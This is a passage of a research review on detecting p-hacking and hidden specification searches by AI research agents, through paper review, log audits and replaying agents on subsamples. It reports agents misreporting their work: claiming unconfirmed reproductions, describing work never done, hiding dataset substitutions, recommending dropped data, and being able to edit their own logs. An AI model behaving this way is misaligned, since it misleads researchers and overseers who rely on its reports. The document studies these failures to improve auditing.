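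Zubeldia and colleagues also ran the reviewers on clean copies of the papers and report "false-positive rates" below 10% for most systems. These rates are the share of flags that an adjudication process, made up mostly of other models, judged clearly false, not the share of sound papers that a reviewer flags. On the 15 clean astrophysics papers, Skepthical raised 106 flags, about seven per paper. Only 2.8% of the flags were clearly false, and the rest were real faults or unclear cases. If one flag were enough to fail a paper, few of these papers would have passed, so a low rate of false flags doesn't make a reviewer usable as a pass-or-fail test.

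Older models often missed even plain contradictions. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, inserted 145 errors into 55 conference submissions, leaving the evidence against each error in the manuscript. For example, the abstract might claim a speed-up of 2.5 times while the results section still gave 2.25. Two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, found 12.1% of the errors when asked for an ordinary review and 22.2% when also told to cross-check the paper's claims. The models also gave papers without inserted errors average scores of 7.0 to 8.1 out of 10, whether human reviewers had rated them highly or poorly.

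A reviewer might become more critical of a flawed paper without mentioning any specific error. Dycke and Gurevych (2026), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, tested for this by comparing reviews of the original and altered versions of 133 papers. Some altered versions had faulty research logic, such as a correlation presented as a cause or a conclusion that included an improvement the experiments never showed. Others had only harmless changes, such as British instead of American spelling.

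The faulty logic had no significant effect on the number of comments about soundness, the share of positive statements or the overall score for any of the automatic reviewers. Dycke and Gurevych calculated the effect size as the difference between the average change after faulty edits and the average change after harmless ones, divided by the standard deviation of the changes after harmless edits. The largest value for any reviewer was 0.13. An artificial reviewer that always mentioned the flaw and lowered its score reached 1.70, so the method could detect a reviewer that noticed the flaw. The prompts asked for reviews rather than a search for errors, and the models, which included GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, are older than those that did well in Zubeldia and colleagues' test. AI reviewers have also accepted papers that were fabricated outright.

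### Searches that the text omits

A checker can find a contradiction by comparing two passages, or a claim with its evidence, but it has to reason about analyses that are missing from the paper to infer a hidden search. A model could be excellent at finding contradictions and no better than chance at inferring hidden searches.

By design, these benchmarks almost exclusively test the first skill. Xi and colleagues told the models that wrote the errors to make each one detectable from the text alone. Alharbi kept the contradicting evidence in place. Zubeldia and colleagues limited their benchmark to objective errors at a specific place in the paper, leaving out missing controls and whether the experiments were adequate. This makes scoring fair, since reviewers shouldn't lose points for missing something they had no way to find. But it also rules out a pair of papers like the two job-training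 reports.

Some planted errors relate to p-hacking but don't test whether a checker can detect a hidden search. One of Alharbi's categories is invalid statistical claims, such as "significantly outperforms the baseline (p = 0.08)". With text-only manuscripts and the ordinary prompt, Pixtral-Large caught 67% of these and Qwen 28%. If the p-value were 0.03, the sentence would contain no contradiction, even if the authors had tried twenty comparisons to get it.

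*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) lists p-hacking among its planted errors. In its example, researchers write that they repeated an experiment with different random seeds and "report the run with the strongest performance". The best system, OpenAIReview running on GPT-5.5, caught 71.6% of all planted errors and 85.2% of those in experimental design and analysis. That category also includes reversed causality and misread results, so 85.2% is not a recall rate for p-hacking. More importantly, the planted sentence discloses the selection, and researchers who hid their search would produce the same paper without that sentence.

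The closest test of the second skill is *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026). Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some by deleting text. GPT-5.5 found 71, the most of the eleven systems tested, and the systems together found 93. The seven that every system missed were all deletions. One of them removed a paper's statements about preregistration and its assurance that it reported all measures, manipulations and exclusions. Without these, a reader can't rule out p-hacking, and a careful reviewer would ask whether there were unreported measures, but no system asked.

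This is one deletion in one paper, and Litvak did not measure false alarms. The test is also easier than inferring whether the authors had searched. A checker could pass by asking for a standard disclosure statement whenever one was missing. It would then send the same request to every honest author who had left the statement out, and it would accept untruthful statements from authors who included them. Agents' assurances deserve particular caution, given how often Gunsilius and colleagues found them wrong.

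Language models seem to be generally weak at noticing missing text. In *AbsenceBench* (2025), models are given an original document and an edited copy and have to identify what was removed. According to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), which studies AI-written clinical notes, models reach F1 scores (a combination of precision and recall) between 86.2% and 99.5% when the edit adds text. Their scores are 56.9% lower on average when the edit removes text. The suggested cause is that transformers, the networks behind these models, work by attending to pieces of text and cannot attend to text that isn't there. Human reviewers may not share this weakness. In an experiment cited in the clinical paper, physicians caught planted omissions about as often as planted factual errors.

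Checking a research paper is harder than the task in *AbsenceBench* because the checker has no original to compare it with. The benchmark also doesn't test whether models notice missing evidence or reasoning steps. Better models may learn to notice when a paper lacks a result readers would expect, such as the full-sample estimate behind a subgroup finding. That would help catch searches that leave such a gap, but it wouldn't help with the two identical reports.

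Agreement with human judgements doesn't test this skill either. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) found that in finance and accounting, a model's opinion of whether an analysis is sound helps predict the editor's decision. In Nguyen and colleagues' study, OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 made more comments on the weaker of two papers in 83% of pairs, with "weaker" judged by citations, review scores and conference decisions. But editors, reviewers and citing authors usually can't see an undisclosed search through analyses, so a p-hacked paper with a striking result may do well by all of these measures.

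No published benchmark appears to test whether a reader can infer an undisclosed search through alternative analyses from an otherwise consistent paper. Until one does, a high recall rate for planted errors is not evidence that an AI reviewer would catch p-hacking.

A checker with only the paper can still ask how many specifications the analyst ran and why it reported this one. But authors may dismiss that question if it appears in every review. Of the OpenAIReview comments that users voted against, Nguyen and colleagues classed 39% as false positives and another 15% as unreasonable requests for detail. And if the analyst was an AI agent, its run record is better evidence than its answer.

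## Checking the code, logs and transcripts

Dong lists three jobs a scientist would give an auditor: reading the code behind a result, confirming that the result came from that code, and checking the data that went in. An agent that hid a specification search can pass all three checks, because its final script can be free of errors, produce the reported number, and use genuine data. To find the search, an auditor also has to account for everything else the agent ran.

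The run record makes it possible to catch illegitimate flexibility, since two agents with identical reports can leave very different logs. But a log doesn't show which runs matter, so the checker has to compare each run with the report.

### A log audit, step by step

To audit a log, the checker lists every analysis the agent ran and matches each claim in the report to the run that produced it. The checker then counts the runs whose results the report leaves out, compares those results with the reported ones, and checks whether the report discloses those runs.

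Suppose an agent studies the job-training scheme and leaves a log of six runs. According to its report, the scheme raised hourly wages by 4.1% among workers under 30 (p = 0.03), and the estimate hardly changed when the agent controlled for industry (p = 0.04).

| Run | Sample | Wage | Controls | Estimate | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All ages | Monthly | Age, education | +0.6% | 0.71 |
| 2 | All ages | Hourly | Age, education | +1.1% | 0.48 |
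| 3 | Under 30 | Hourly | Age, education | +3.4% | 0.09 |
| 4 | Under 30 | Hourly | Age, education, region | Script crashed | None |
| 5 | Under 30 | Hourly | Age, education, region | +4.1% | 0.03 |
| 6 | Under 30 | Hourly | Age, education, region, industry | +3.9% | 0.04 |

The list should include crashed runs, because a script can print an estimate before it stops. Run 4 stopped at a misspelt column name before it fitted anything, and run 5 is the same analysis with the spelling corrected, so the list contains five estimates.

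The claims here are easy to match to runs, since the main result comes from run 5 and the robustness check from run 6. A claim that matched no run would be a different problem, because the agent would have invented the number, copied it from somewhere, or deleted the run that produced it.

The report leaves out runs 1, 2 and 3, which all gave smaller estimates and larger p-values than the two runs it includes. There are ten ways to pick two runs out of five, so an agent that ignored the results would pick the two with the smallest p-values one time in ten. This is weak evidence of selection. The agent may have had a legitimate reason to report the later runs, because agents correct mistakes as they work and their later analyses are often better.

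The last and simplest step is to check disclosure. The report fails because it never mentions monthly wages or the full sample. It would have passed with two more sentences giving the other three estimates.

The checker now knows that the agent left out less favourable results, but has to read what happened between the runs to find out whether those results influenced its choices. If the agent wrote after run 2 that there was no overall effect and that younger workers might be worth a try, it chose the sample because of the results. But the agent may have saved a plan before run 1 that named workers under 30 as the sample and hourly wages as the outcome, because the scheme admitted nobody older and paid by the hour. In that case, runs 1 and 2 were probably tests of the code, and the checker would still have to find out why the agent added a control for region after run 3 gave p = 0.09.

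### An auditor with and without the record

*The more you automate, the less you see* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2026) measured how much access to the run record helps an AI auditor. The figures here come from the September 2025 preprint, which describes the experiment in detail. The experiment used research projects from Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that take a machine-learning project from an idea to a finished paper. Both systems date from 2025 and ran on models that are now well behind the best, so current agents may behave differently.

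The auditor looked for four pitfalls. Inappropriate benchmark selection means testing a method on datasets that are easy or poorly suited to the question. Data leakage means letting the test data influence how a model is trained or tuned. Metric misuse means reporting the measure that makes the result look best, and post-hoc selection bias means trying several candidates on the test data and reporting the best. Leakage is often a coding error, but the others can be forms of specification search or cherry-picking of baselines.

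For each pitfall, Luo and colleagues assembled 200 projects, half with the pitfall and half without, and labelled them by hand before the auditor saw them. If the two systems had rarely or never produced a pitfall, the researchers inserted it themselves. To create leakage, for example, they changed a project's code so that the training data included the test data, then edited the logs to match.

The auditor was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fairly small model. In one condition it received the task description, the paper and a list of rules for detecting the pitfall. In the other it also received the code and logs. It answered yes or no and explained its answer. To detect post-hoc selection, it had to check whether the logs contained several runs and the paper reported only the one with the best test score.

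| Pitfall | Recall, paper only | False-alarm rate, paper only | Recall, with code and logs | False-alarm rate, with code and logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark selection | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Metric misuse | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Post-hoc selection | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |
| All four | 47% | 44% | 78% | 30% |

The auditor was right 51.4% of the time with the paper alone, about as often as a coin toss, and 74.0% of the time with the code and logs. The peer-reviewed version appeared in October 2026. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) gives its figures as 53.7% from the manuscript alone and 81.5% with the workflow artifacts.

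Post-hoc selection is the closest of the four to a hidden specification search. With only the paper, the auditor flagged faulty projects barely more often than sound ones. Access to the record doubled its recall and left its false-alarm rate almost unchanged.

Luo and colleagues describe inserting faults by changing the code and logs. If they left the papers unchanged, an auditor that saw only the papers could not have detected those faults. The experiment is therefore better evidence about where signs of a fault appear than about how well a model reads papers.

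The false-alarm rates are too high for the auditor to decide cases alone. Suppose 200 of 1,000 analyses involve post-hoc selection. At the rates in the table, the auditor would flag 134 of them along with 216 sound analyses, a precision of 38%. The auditor is still accurate enough to help choose which records a person should read first.

Some details of the experiment cast doubt on its exact numbers. The printed prompt for post-hoc selection ends with a question about whether the paper involves data leakage, apparently left over from another prompt. If the experiment used that wording, it may have lowered the auditor's accuracy on post-hoc selection. Luo and colleagues also report p-values below 10⁻⁷ for the gain on every pitfall. With 200 projects per condition, the p-value is about 0.002 for the gain in accuracy on benchmark selection (57.5% to 72.5%) and about 0.001 for the gain on post-hoc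 selection (53.5% to 70.0%). Both gains remain significant after correction for four tests, but the evidence for them is much weaker than reported.

### Suspicious choices with dull explanations

Luo and colleagues also gave the two systems controlled tasks to see how they made the choices that an auditor might suspect. The tasks used an invented problem in which a program has to decide whether a string of coloured shapes obeys a hidden rule. Because the problem was new, the researchers could control how hard and how noisy each dataset was.

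In the benchmark test, the systems chose four datasets from a list of 20. Agent Laboratory made a choice in 945 of 1,000 runs, and in 82.4% of those it took the first four on the list, however the list was ordered. A reader of the paper might wonder why it used those four, and the reason was their position on the list, not their results.

The AI Scientist v2 chose datasets from the easiest group 18.0% of the time when its prompt omitted the best accuracy so far on each dataset, and 47.1% of the time when the prompt included those accuracies. It made these choices while writing up its research idea, before running any experiment. An audit that listed only the runs would miss this selection, because the accuracies that seem to have guided it were in the prompt. A log audit should therefore cover the results the agent was shown as well as the results it produced.

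The metric test offered two equally good measures of accuracy. The researchers added noise that lowered one of them, so that a system could look better by reporting only the other. When the prompt listed shape-weighted accuracy first, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs, including the ten in which it was the worse one. With the order reversed, it reported both measures in 17 runs and only the favourable one in three. The traces from the first set of runs showed that it chose the metric while planning, before it had any results. A checker with only the paper could mistake a single reported metric for cherry-picking, but the order of events in the log would rule that out.

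The AI Scientist v2 reported both measures in 22 of 40 runs. In most of the other runs, it substituted measures nobody had asked for, such as training loss. Luo and colleagues found no evidence of intentional misuse by either system.

To test The AI Scientist v2 for leakage, the researchers corrupted 20% or 30% of the test labels, so a legitimate method should have scored no more than about 80% or 70%. Three runs reported 100%, which led the researchers to check the code. They found that the system had replaced the supplied datasets with smaller samples or data it had made itself, and had not leaked the test data. Its papers did not always disclose the replacement.

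### Tracing claims to runs

Auditors of newer agents have mostly worked on the second step, matching claims to the runs behind them. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) had four agents try to reproduce one result from each of 100 machine-learning papers. It fixed the result, the tolerance and the computing budget before any agent started.

The auditor, Claude Sonnet 5, treats the claims in the agent's final report as unverified. It traces each number to the command that produced it and checks that the agent used the right data and settings. If the record leaves a claim in doubt, the auditor writes its own script to recalculate the number from the saved outputs, but it doesn't rerun the experiment. Ordinary code then turns the auditor's findings into a score. A serious violation, such as copying the target number from the paper, sets the score to zero.

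This auditor agreed fairly well with human graders. Three people scored all 396 runs that had started, without seeing the auditor's scores. The auditor's verdicts on whether a result had been reproduced matched theirs with an F1 score of 0.82. The auditor confirmed 73 reproductions. If the graders had also confirmed 73, an F1 of 0.82 would mean that about 60 were confirmed by both. Only one person graded each run, so the figure can't be compared with how often two people would agree.

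The agents' own verdicts were much less reliable. They claimed 128 reproductions, 55 more than the auditor confirmed. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 when the auditor confirmed 10. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the strongest of the four, claimed 19, fewer than the 27 the auditor confirmed.

RECLAIM fixes the target and the configuration, which leaves the analyst little freedom. An agent could still repeat a training run with new random seeds until a result fell within the tolerance, then report only that run. An auditor that traced the reported number to its run would find that the run was real. The F1 score doesn't show whether Claude would have noticed the unreported runs.

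AI reviewers can also check claims against code in human research. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. One scientist described an AI reviewer that opened a paper's Python scripts and found two discrepancies. The paper reported 1,000 random iterations of a validation procedure, but the code ran 68 fixed splits, one for each brain region. The paper also reported nine predictors, but the code had seven. Such checks are useful and require only the final code. But published code seldom includes abandoned analyses, so this kind of review stops at the second step of the audit.

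### Most AI-written papers fail an integrity check

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of current agents on open-ended work. Ten scientists, most with ties to US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-up studies to existing papers in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing. Each of nine agents attempted all 15 studies, with no time limit, and submitted a paper with code and logs for each.

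GPT-6 Astra judged the resulting 135 submissions against a list of integrity questions written for each study. According to *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a follow-up on the same papers, the questions covered issues such as whether reported values trace to recorded outputs and whether the described method matches the code. The judge marked each item as passed, failed or undetermined, cited its evidence, and assessed every submission four times.

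Of the 135 submissions, 114 failed. Most often, the paper reported work the agent had never done, did not match the code or the protocol, or contained numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence. The agents had received the rules in advance, including the requirement that every number in the paper trace to a log entry.

A submission had to pass every integrity question, so a single mismatch was enough to fail it. The 114 failures are therefore not a count of hidden searches, and selective reporting is not among the most common reasons that Lee and colleagues list. An agent could also run thirty specifications, log them all accurately, report only the best one and still satisfy the rule that every number in the paper must trace to the logs. Detecting that search requires checking the logs for specifications that the paper leaves out.

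GPT-6 Astra was both the judge and one of the nine agents being judged. Of the 21 submissions that passed, GPT-6 Astra wrote 11, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 6 and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote 4. GPT-6 Astra may well be the most careful of the nine, but judges often favour answers from their own model family. A second judge from another company would help to separate the two explanations.

This kind of audit takes much less time than the research. The agents took an average of 14.4 hours per submission, and the judging took 28 minutes. *FARS* (2026), which describes a system that generated 166 papers, similarly requires its reviewers to check each manuscript against the code, logs and raw outputs for eight kinds of integrity failure, such as references to papers that don't exist.

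Other audits check whether the agent cheated to get its score. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) gives agents the datasets and baselines from five published papers and asks them to invent a better method. An inspection agent then reads the logs, version history and file changes. It looks for edits to the grading scripts, leaked test data, hard-coded results and suspiciously perfect metrics.

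Garikaparthi and colleagues developed it by planting known forms of cheating and refining the instructions in response. Success on those cases is weak evidence that it would catch unfamiliar ones. Its task is also easier in one respect than finding a specification search. A single edit to the grading script is close to proof of a violation because an agent has no good reason to make one, whereas it has many good reasons to fit a second model.

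Checkers can run code as well as read it. In the project with 936 autonomous agents, running the code caught faults that text-only review had missed. In Dong's study of scientific code, 81 programs had failed their tests. The two auditing models missed 7 of these in all sixteen readings when the task text presented the whole research problem, and 19 when it presented a single step. Running the reported script is less useful for detecting a specification search, because that script usually works. The checker learns more from running the abandoned scripts, particularly if the agent saved the code but not the estimates.

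### Requests for a favourable result

When a person works with an agent over many exchanges, the record also includes the person's requests. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that Meta's staff use to analyse A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product on randomly chosen groups of users.

The design matches claims to runs. The language model chooses the procedures, but ordinary code computes every number. A separate tool blocks the report if any table or figure lacks a link to the output it came from.

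P-hacking still happened. In a number of sessions the agent itself recommended it, for example by suggesting that the user remove readings from unfavourable days. In others, users requested it. One asked, "Is there any 7-day period where [treatment group] is stat-sig?" Another had found that the result became significant without a certain date, and wanted the agent to look for valid reasons to drop it. The agent occasionally went along with such requests.

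The first of those questions is a request for a specification search. A 28-day experiment contains 22 seven-day periods. If the new version has no effect and the days are independent, the chance that at least one period is significant is between 19% and 68%. The lower figure is based on only the four weeks that don't overlap, and the higher one is based on treating all 22 periods as independent. Whatever number the agent then reports will be correct and link to a genuine output.

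Meta now audits completed sessions for searches across metrics or time periods, data excluded after the results were in, and experiments extended after someone saw the results. The audit covers both what users request and what the agent proposes. To avoid flagging ordinary troubleshooting, it separates exploration, in which users and the agent may look anywhere, from decisions to launch a product, which should rest on metrics, criteria and a duration fixed before the experiment began.

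This distinction is probably the most useful part of the design, because it gives the auditor something to compare the session with. It is fine to examine thirty metrics to find a bug, or to examine thirty and then base the launch on the metric chosen at the start. But Daley and colleagues give no recall or false-alarm rate for the audit, so we don't know how many illegitimate requests it catches. Their account is evidence only that such requests occur and that a company thinks they are worth checking for.

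### Where log audits break

The most practical obstacle is the length of the log. A checker that starts from a claim can search the log for the matching number and ignore the rest, so auditors can trace claims in records with hundreds of steps. When a run is omitted from the report, the checker has no reported number to search for and has to go through the whole log. If the log is too long for the model to read at once, the checker must split it up or work from summaries, which may omit the same runs as the report.

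A program could help by extracting every command that fits a model, but one command inside a loop can fit many models. A script that loops over 200 sets of controls and prints only the smallest p-value appears in the log as one run with one result. The checker has to read the code and the log together to notice that 199 estimates are missing.

Even a complete log covers only one session. If a user spreads the six runs from the job-training example across six sessions, each log passes the audit. A company that runs the agent on its own platform could collect the logs from every session that used the same data, but a journal that receives one folder from an author could not.

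People can also steer an analysis without leaving much of a trace. Suppose the user reads the result of run 2 and types, "Use workers under 30 instead," and the agent complies. The transcript shows that the instruction came after an estimate, but supervisors give instructions like this all the time, often because they know something about the data. If the user first tried the younger sample in a spreadsheet, the agent's record won't include the result that prompted the instruction. A checker can flag the timing and ask for a reason, but must then judge whether the reason is good.

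The agent can often edit the record too, because it usually has permission to change files in its working folder, which may include the logs. It can do this without a dishonest motive, since users routinely ask agents to tidy a project before sharing it, and tidying removes abandoned scripts. Luo and colleagues' procedure shows that an edited log may contain little evidence of the changes. They rewrote logs to fit the faults they had inserted, and the auditor had no original to compare them with. Someone could remove runs in the same way.

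A log is harder to alter if the system around the agent writes it. ResearchGym records the agent's commands and code edits as they happen. It also provides a version history of the folder, but the agent is only encouraged, not required, to save versions regularly. For peer review, *Review the Code, Not the Story* (2026) similarly proposes that the journal or conference run the submitted code and generate the document that reviewers read, so that authors could not rewrite it to hide a limitation. This would stop authors from misdescribing what they submitted, but they would still choose what to submit. That is one reason for proposals to record runs in tamper-resistant ledgers.

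The hardest choices to catch are those the agent makes after looking at the data but before running a model, as in the minimum-wage example. While cleaning the job-training data, the agent might print a table of average wages that shows a gap between trained and untrained workers only among those under 30, then fit a single model to that group.

A careful checker who listed every command that displayed the outcome would find the table and know that the agent could have seen the gap before choosing the sample. But the agent may have intended to study younger workers all along without recording its reasons. To tell whether the gap influenced the choice, the checker would need to know which sample the agent would have chosen if the gap had been among the older workers, and the log records only what the agent did with the data it had.

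## Replaying the agent to measure how far results drove its choices

A checker can run the agent on altered data to find out which workers it would have studied if the wage gap had appeared among the older ones, which a log can't show. Anyone who has an agent's instructions can reset it and rerun it this way, but this is impossible with a human analyst. Gunsilius and colleagues used this difference to build a method that measures how strongly an agent's choice of analysis depended on the results, and then corrects the reported p-value. The method needs only the analysis the agent reports on each dataset, not a list of the specifications it tried or a record of its reasoning.

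### From replays to a corrected p-value

Suppose the agent reports that the job-training scheme raised wages among workers under 30, with a p-value of u = 0.03, and leaves the script that produced this number. The checker then takes five steps.

1. Draw many random subsamples from the original data, each much smaller than the full dataset.
2. Run the agent's final script, unchanged, on every subsample and note the p-value.
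3. Sort the subsamples into a favourable group, where the p-value is at or below u, and an unfavourable group, where it is above u.
4. Reset the agent and give it the original prompt with one subsample in place of the full data. Repeat this with a new subsample each time until both groups have enough replays.
5. Count how often the agent picks its original analysis again. Call this share a₁ in the favourable group and a₀ in the unfavourable group.

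If the results didn't influence its choice, the agent should pick the analysis about equally often in both groups. If a₁ is much larger than a₀, the agent tends to report this analysis when its results look good.

The correction follows from Bayes' rule. If the scheme has no effect and the test is sound, the chance of a p-value at or below u is u itself. But the reader sees this p-value only because the agent chose this analysis, so the relevant chance is the one among datasets on which the agent would have chosen it:

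P(p ≤ u | chosen) = P(p ≤ u) × P(chosen | p ≤ u) / P(chosen)

The first term on the right is u and the second is a₁. The agent's overall chance of choosing the analysis is a weighted average of its chances in the two groups, u·a₁ + (1 − u)·a₀. This gives

corrected p = u·a₁ / (u·a₁ + (1 − u)·a₀)

The selection multiplier is the corrected p-value divided by the reported one, or a₁ / (u·a₁ + (1 − u)·a₀). It equals the agent's chance of choosing the analysis when the p-value is at least as favourable as the reported one, divided by the agent's overall chance of choosing it.

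Suppose the agent picks the under-30 analysis in 80% of favourable replays and 40% of unfavourable ones. The numerator is 0.03 × 0.8, or 0.024, and the denominator is 0.024 + 0.97 × 0.4, or 0.412. The multiplier is about 1.9, which raises the p-value from 0.03 to about 0.058, so the result is no longer significant at the 5% level. If the agent picked the analysis equally often in both kinds of replay (a₁ = a₀), the multiplier would be 1 and the p-value would stay at 0.03. If it never picked the analysis in unfavourable replays, the corrected p-value would be 1.

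The same reasoning applies to the agent that plots teenage and adult employment and tests only the group that moved more. If the teenagers' p-value is t, the adults' is larger with probability 1 − t. Averaged over all values of t up to u, the agent picks the teenagers with probability 1 − u/2, compared with one half overall. The multiplier is therefore 2 − u, and a p-value of 0.05 becomes 0.0975. This is the false-positive rate calculated earlier, and replay can recover it even though the log contains only one test.

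The approach builds on *Selective inference is easier with p-values* (Sood, 2024), which shows that the p-values from most standard tests, including F-tests and permutation tests, allow valid inference after any selection procedure. Gunsilius and colleagues add a way to estimate the selection when nobody can write down the agent's rule.

### Why the replays use subsamples

Replays are informative only if the agent treats the altered data as an ordinary dataset. The usual way to imitate new data is the bootstrap, which draws rows at random from the original dataset and puts each row back before drawing the next. This almost always produces duplicates. Even when only 200 rows are drawn from 2,000, the chance of having no duplicates is less than 1 in 10,000. An agent may notice the duplicates and delete them or change its analysis, which it would not have done with real data.

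Gunsilius and colleagues therefore draw subsamples without replacement. If the original rows are independent draws from a population, 200 distinct rows picked at random have the same distribution as a new survey of 200 people. In early experiments, agents also noticed that the codebook gave a different sample size from the data file, and spent part of their analysis trying to reconcile the two, so the researchers changed the codebook to match each subsample.

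The subsamples also have to be small relative to the full dataset. Something in the full data may have led the agent to its analysis, and a large subsample would probably share that feature. Gunsilius and colleagues prove that this changes the agent's overall chance of choosing the analysis by at most

√((m / 2n) × ln(1/s))

where m is the size of the subsample, n is the size of the full dataset, and s is the agent's chance of choosing the analysis on fresh data of full size. The limit shrinks to zero as m/n does, but it is loose at practical sizes. With m/n at 0.1 and s at 0.5, it allows an error of 19 percentage points. This is a worst case, so the evidence that the method works at such sizes has to come from simulations.

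### Agents on data with no effects

Gunsilius and colleagues simulated 100 randomised trials of an employment-support scheme. Each trial had 2,000 participants and nine outcomes, such as earnings and psychological distress, measured after 6 and 12 months. The scheme had no effect on any outcome. They prompted the agent for "one compelling, defensible finding" and encouraged it to compare outcomes, follow-up points and groups of participants. The last two columns of the table cover only the reports with a significant main result.

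| Agent | Reports with a significant main result | Median number of tests the agent said it ran | Share in which it applied its own correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% | 90 | 58% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% | 312 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% | 342 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% | 378 | 96% |

The rates in the table measure misleading p-values rather than misconduct, because the prompt invited the agent to search and asked it to discuss the alternatives. The number of tests is again a poor guide, because Claude Opus 5.5 counted the most tests and reported the fewest significant results.

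The researchers tried the correction on these data only with GPT-6-Luna. They used 640 replays per dataset and counted a corrected result as significant only if the upper confidence limit of its p-value was below 0.05. Of 99 usable datasets, 97 had a significant p-value before the correction. Only 5 did after it, a false-positive rate of 5.1%. With so few datasets, the true rate after correction could plausibly be from 2% to 11%.

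In 19 of the 99 cases, the agent never picked its original analysis again in either group. The method then has no estimate, so it treats the result as not significant. This is a safe default, but it means some of the improvement comes from cases in which the method gave no answer. Across all replays, the agent picked its original analysis 10.1% of the time in the favourable group and 0.31% in the unfavourable group. Among analyses that it picked again in both groups, the median multiplier was 19.

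Real data gave similar results. The researchers took three published experiments, on workplace wellness, financial information for mothers, and ethical purchasing, and assigned an imaginary treatment or reshuffled the real one so that any effect would be due to chance. GPT-6-Luna reported a significant result on 97% of the 102 datasets. After correction, the result was still significant on 5.9% of the datasets.

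In the strongest check, the researchers dictated the selection rules so that they could calculate the correct p-value. They gave GPT-6-Luna a menu of 108 regressions on immigration and support for welfare. Under one rule, it had to report a named regression if that estimate was negative and significant, and otherwise the most negative alternative. It picked the named regression in 198 of 200 favourable replays and 9 of 200 unfavourable ones, which raised the p-value from 0.026 to 0.366. Ordinary code that applied the same rule to 20,000 subsamples gave 0.350.

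A correction that rejected every result would prevent false positives, so the researchers tested whether real effects remained significant after it. When the simulated scheme raised employment by 6.2 percentage points after a year, a test planned in advance found the effect 79% of the time, and the agent's result was significant after correction 49% of the time. With an effect of 9.6 points, the figures were 99% and 88%. The gap arose partly because the agent sometimes reported an outcome that the scheme didn't affect.

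### Minimum wages and immigration

The method also measures selection when nobody knows the true effect. Gunsilius and colleagues gave agents the data from Card and Krueger's 1994 study of 410 fast-food restaurants in New Jersey and Pennsylvania, surveyed before and after New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05. They told the agents to report the "most statistically compelling finding" among the analyses the agents could justify. In a second application, the user worked with groups that favour more open immigration and wanted the most compelling finding on whether immigration erodes support for the welfare state.

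| Data and agent | Reported p | Picked again, favourable | Picked again, unfavourable | Multiplier | Corrected p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum wage, GPT-6-Luna | 0.025 | 12.6% | 7.2% | 1.72 | 0.043 |
| Minimum wage, GPT-6.1-Terra | 0.028 | 23.4% | 12.7% | 1.79 | 0.051 |
| Minimum wage, GPT-6.1-Sol | 0.027 | 18.1% | 8.9% | 1.98 | 0.053 |
| Minimum wage, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.041 | 90.2% | 90.4% | 1.00 | 0.041 |
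| Immigration, GPT-6-Luna | 0.012 | 15.8% | 6.4% | 2.42 | 0.030 |

In the minimum-wage data, GPT-6-Luna estimated that the increase had added about three employees per restaurant. The corrected p-value is still below 0.05, but its upper confidence limit is 0.052, so the result fails the stricter test used in the simulations. How to measure employment and whether to control for the restaurant chain were the choices that affected significance most. Across the replays, agents picked each of the main options between 2 and 12.6 times as often when it gave the most significant result. But they still used full-time-equivalent employment without managers 39% of the time when another measure would have given a smaller p-value, so significance was not all that drove their choices.

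A second AI model, GPT-6.1-Sol, also read each replay's description and code, with the estimates and p-values removed, and found no major methodological error in 98.5% of the replays. Almost every analysis was sound on its own, but the results had influenced which one the agent reported.

Claude Sonnet 5.5, by contrast, refused to put its most significant estimate first on the full dataset. It explained that it had looked at about 30 results and that choosing the best would make the evidence seem stronger than it was. A log audit that counted alternative results might have flagged those 30, even though the multiplier was 1.00. The agent mentioned Card and Krueger in 18.7% of its sessions, so it may have been following a study it recognised. But the multiplier was 1.01 when the researchers disguised the data, which suggests that recognition was not the main reason. The model did not show the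 same restraint in the simulated trials, where it reported a significant result 74% of the time.

In the immigration data, GPT-6-Luna ran the same regression for six survey questions on what governments should be responsible for. It chose these six near the start, and after the first regression it described the other five as a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision to stop or change the model". All six estimates were negative. It led with support for the unemployed because that question had "the clearest negative estimate", although the user would have preferred the opposite finding.

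The results still influenced which question the agent chose, even though the search was limited to six, and the multiplier of 2.42 is the highest in the table. Even so, the corrected p-value was 0.030, with an upper limit below 0.05, so this result passes the stricter test.

### Why agents' own corrections fail

In the minimum-wage data, GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 specifications and, without being told to, applied a Holm correction. Like Bonferroni, Holm multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, which raised GPT-6.1-Sol's p-value from 0.027 to 0.70.

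Such a correction is valid if the list of tests is fixed before anyone sees the data and includes every analysis that the agent might have reported on any dataset. The agents instead counted the tests they happened to run. GPT-6.1-Sol's count ranged from 6 to 194 across subsamples, and at least a quarter of its replays chose an analysis that was not among the original 26. The replays reported 129 distinct analyses in all, and a Bonferroni correction for even 38 of them would raise the p-value of 0.027 to 1. So the agent's list was incomplete, yet correcting for it was already enough to make the finding non-significant. The replay correction gave 0.053 because it depends only on how much the results influenced the choice of this analysis.

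Bonferroni also applies the same correction to every analysis. An agent's default specification, which it reports on almost any data, needs little correction. A rare specification that it reports only when the result is significant may need a larger correction than one based on the number of tests.

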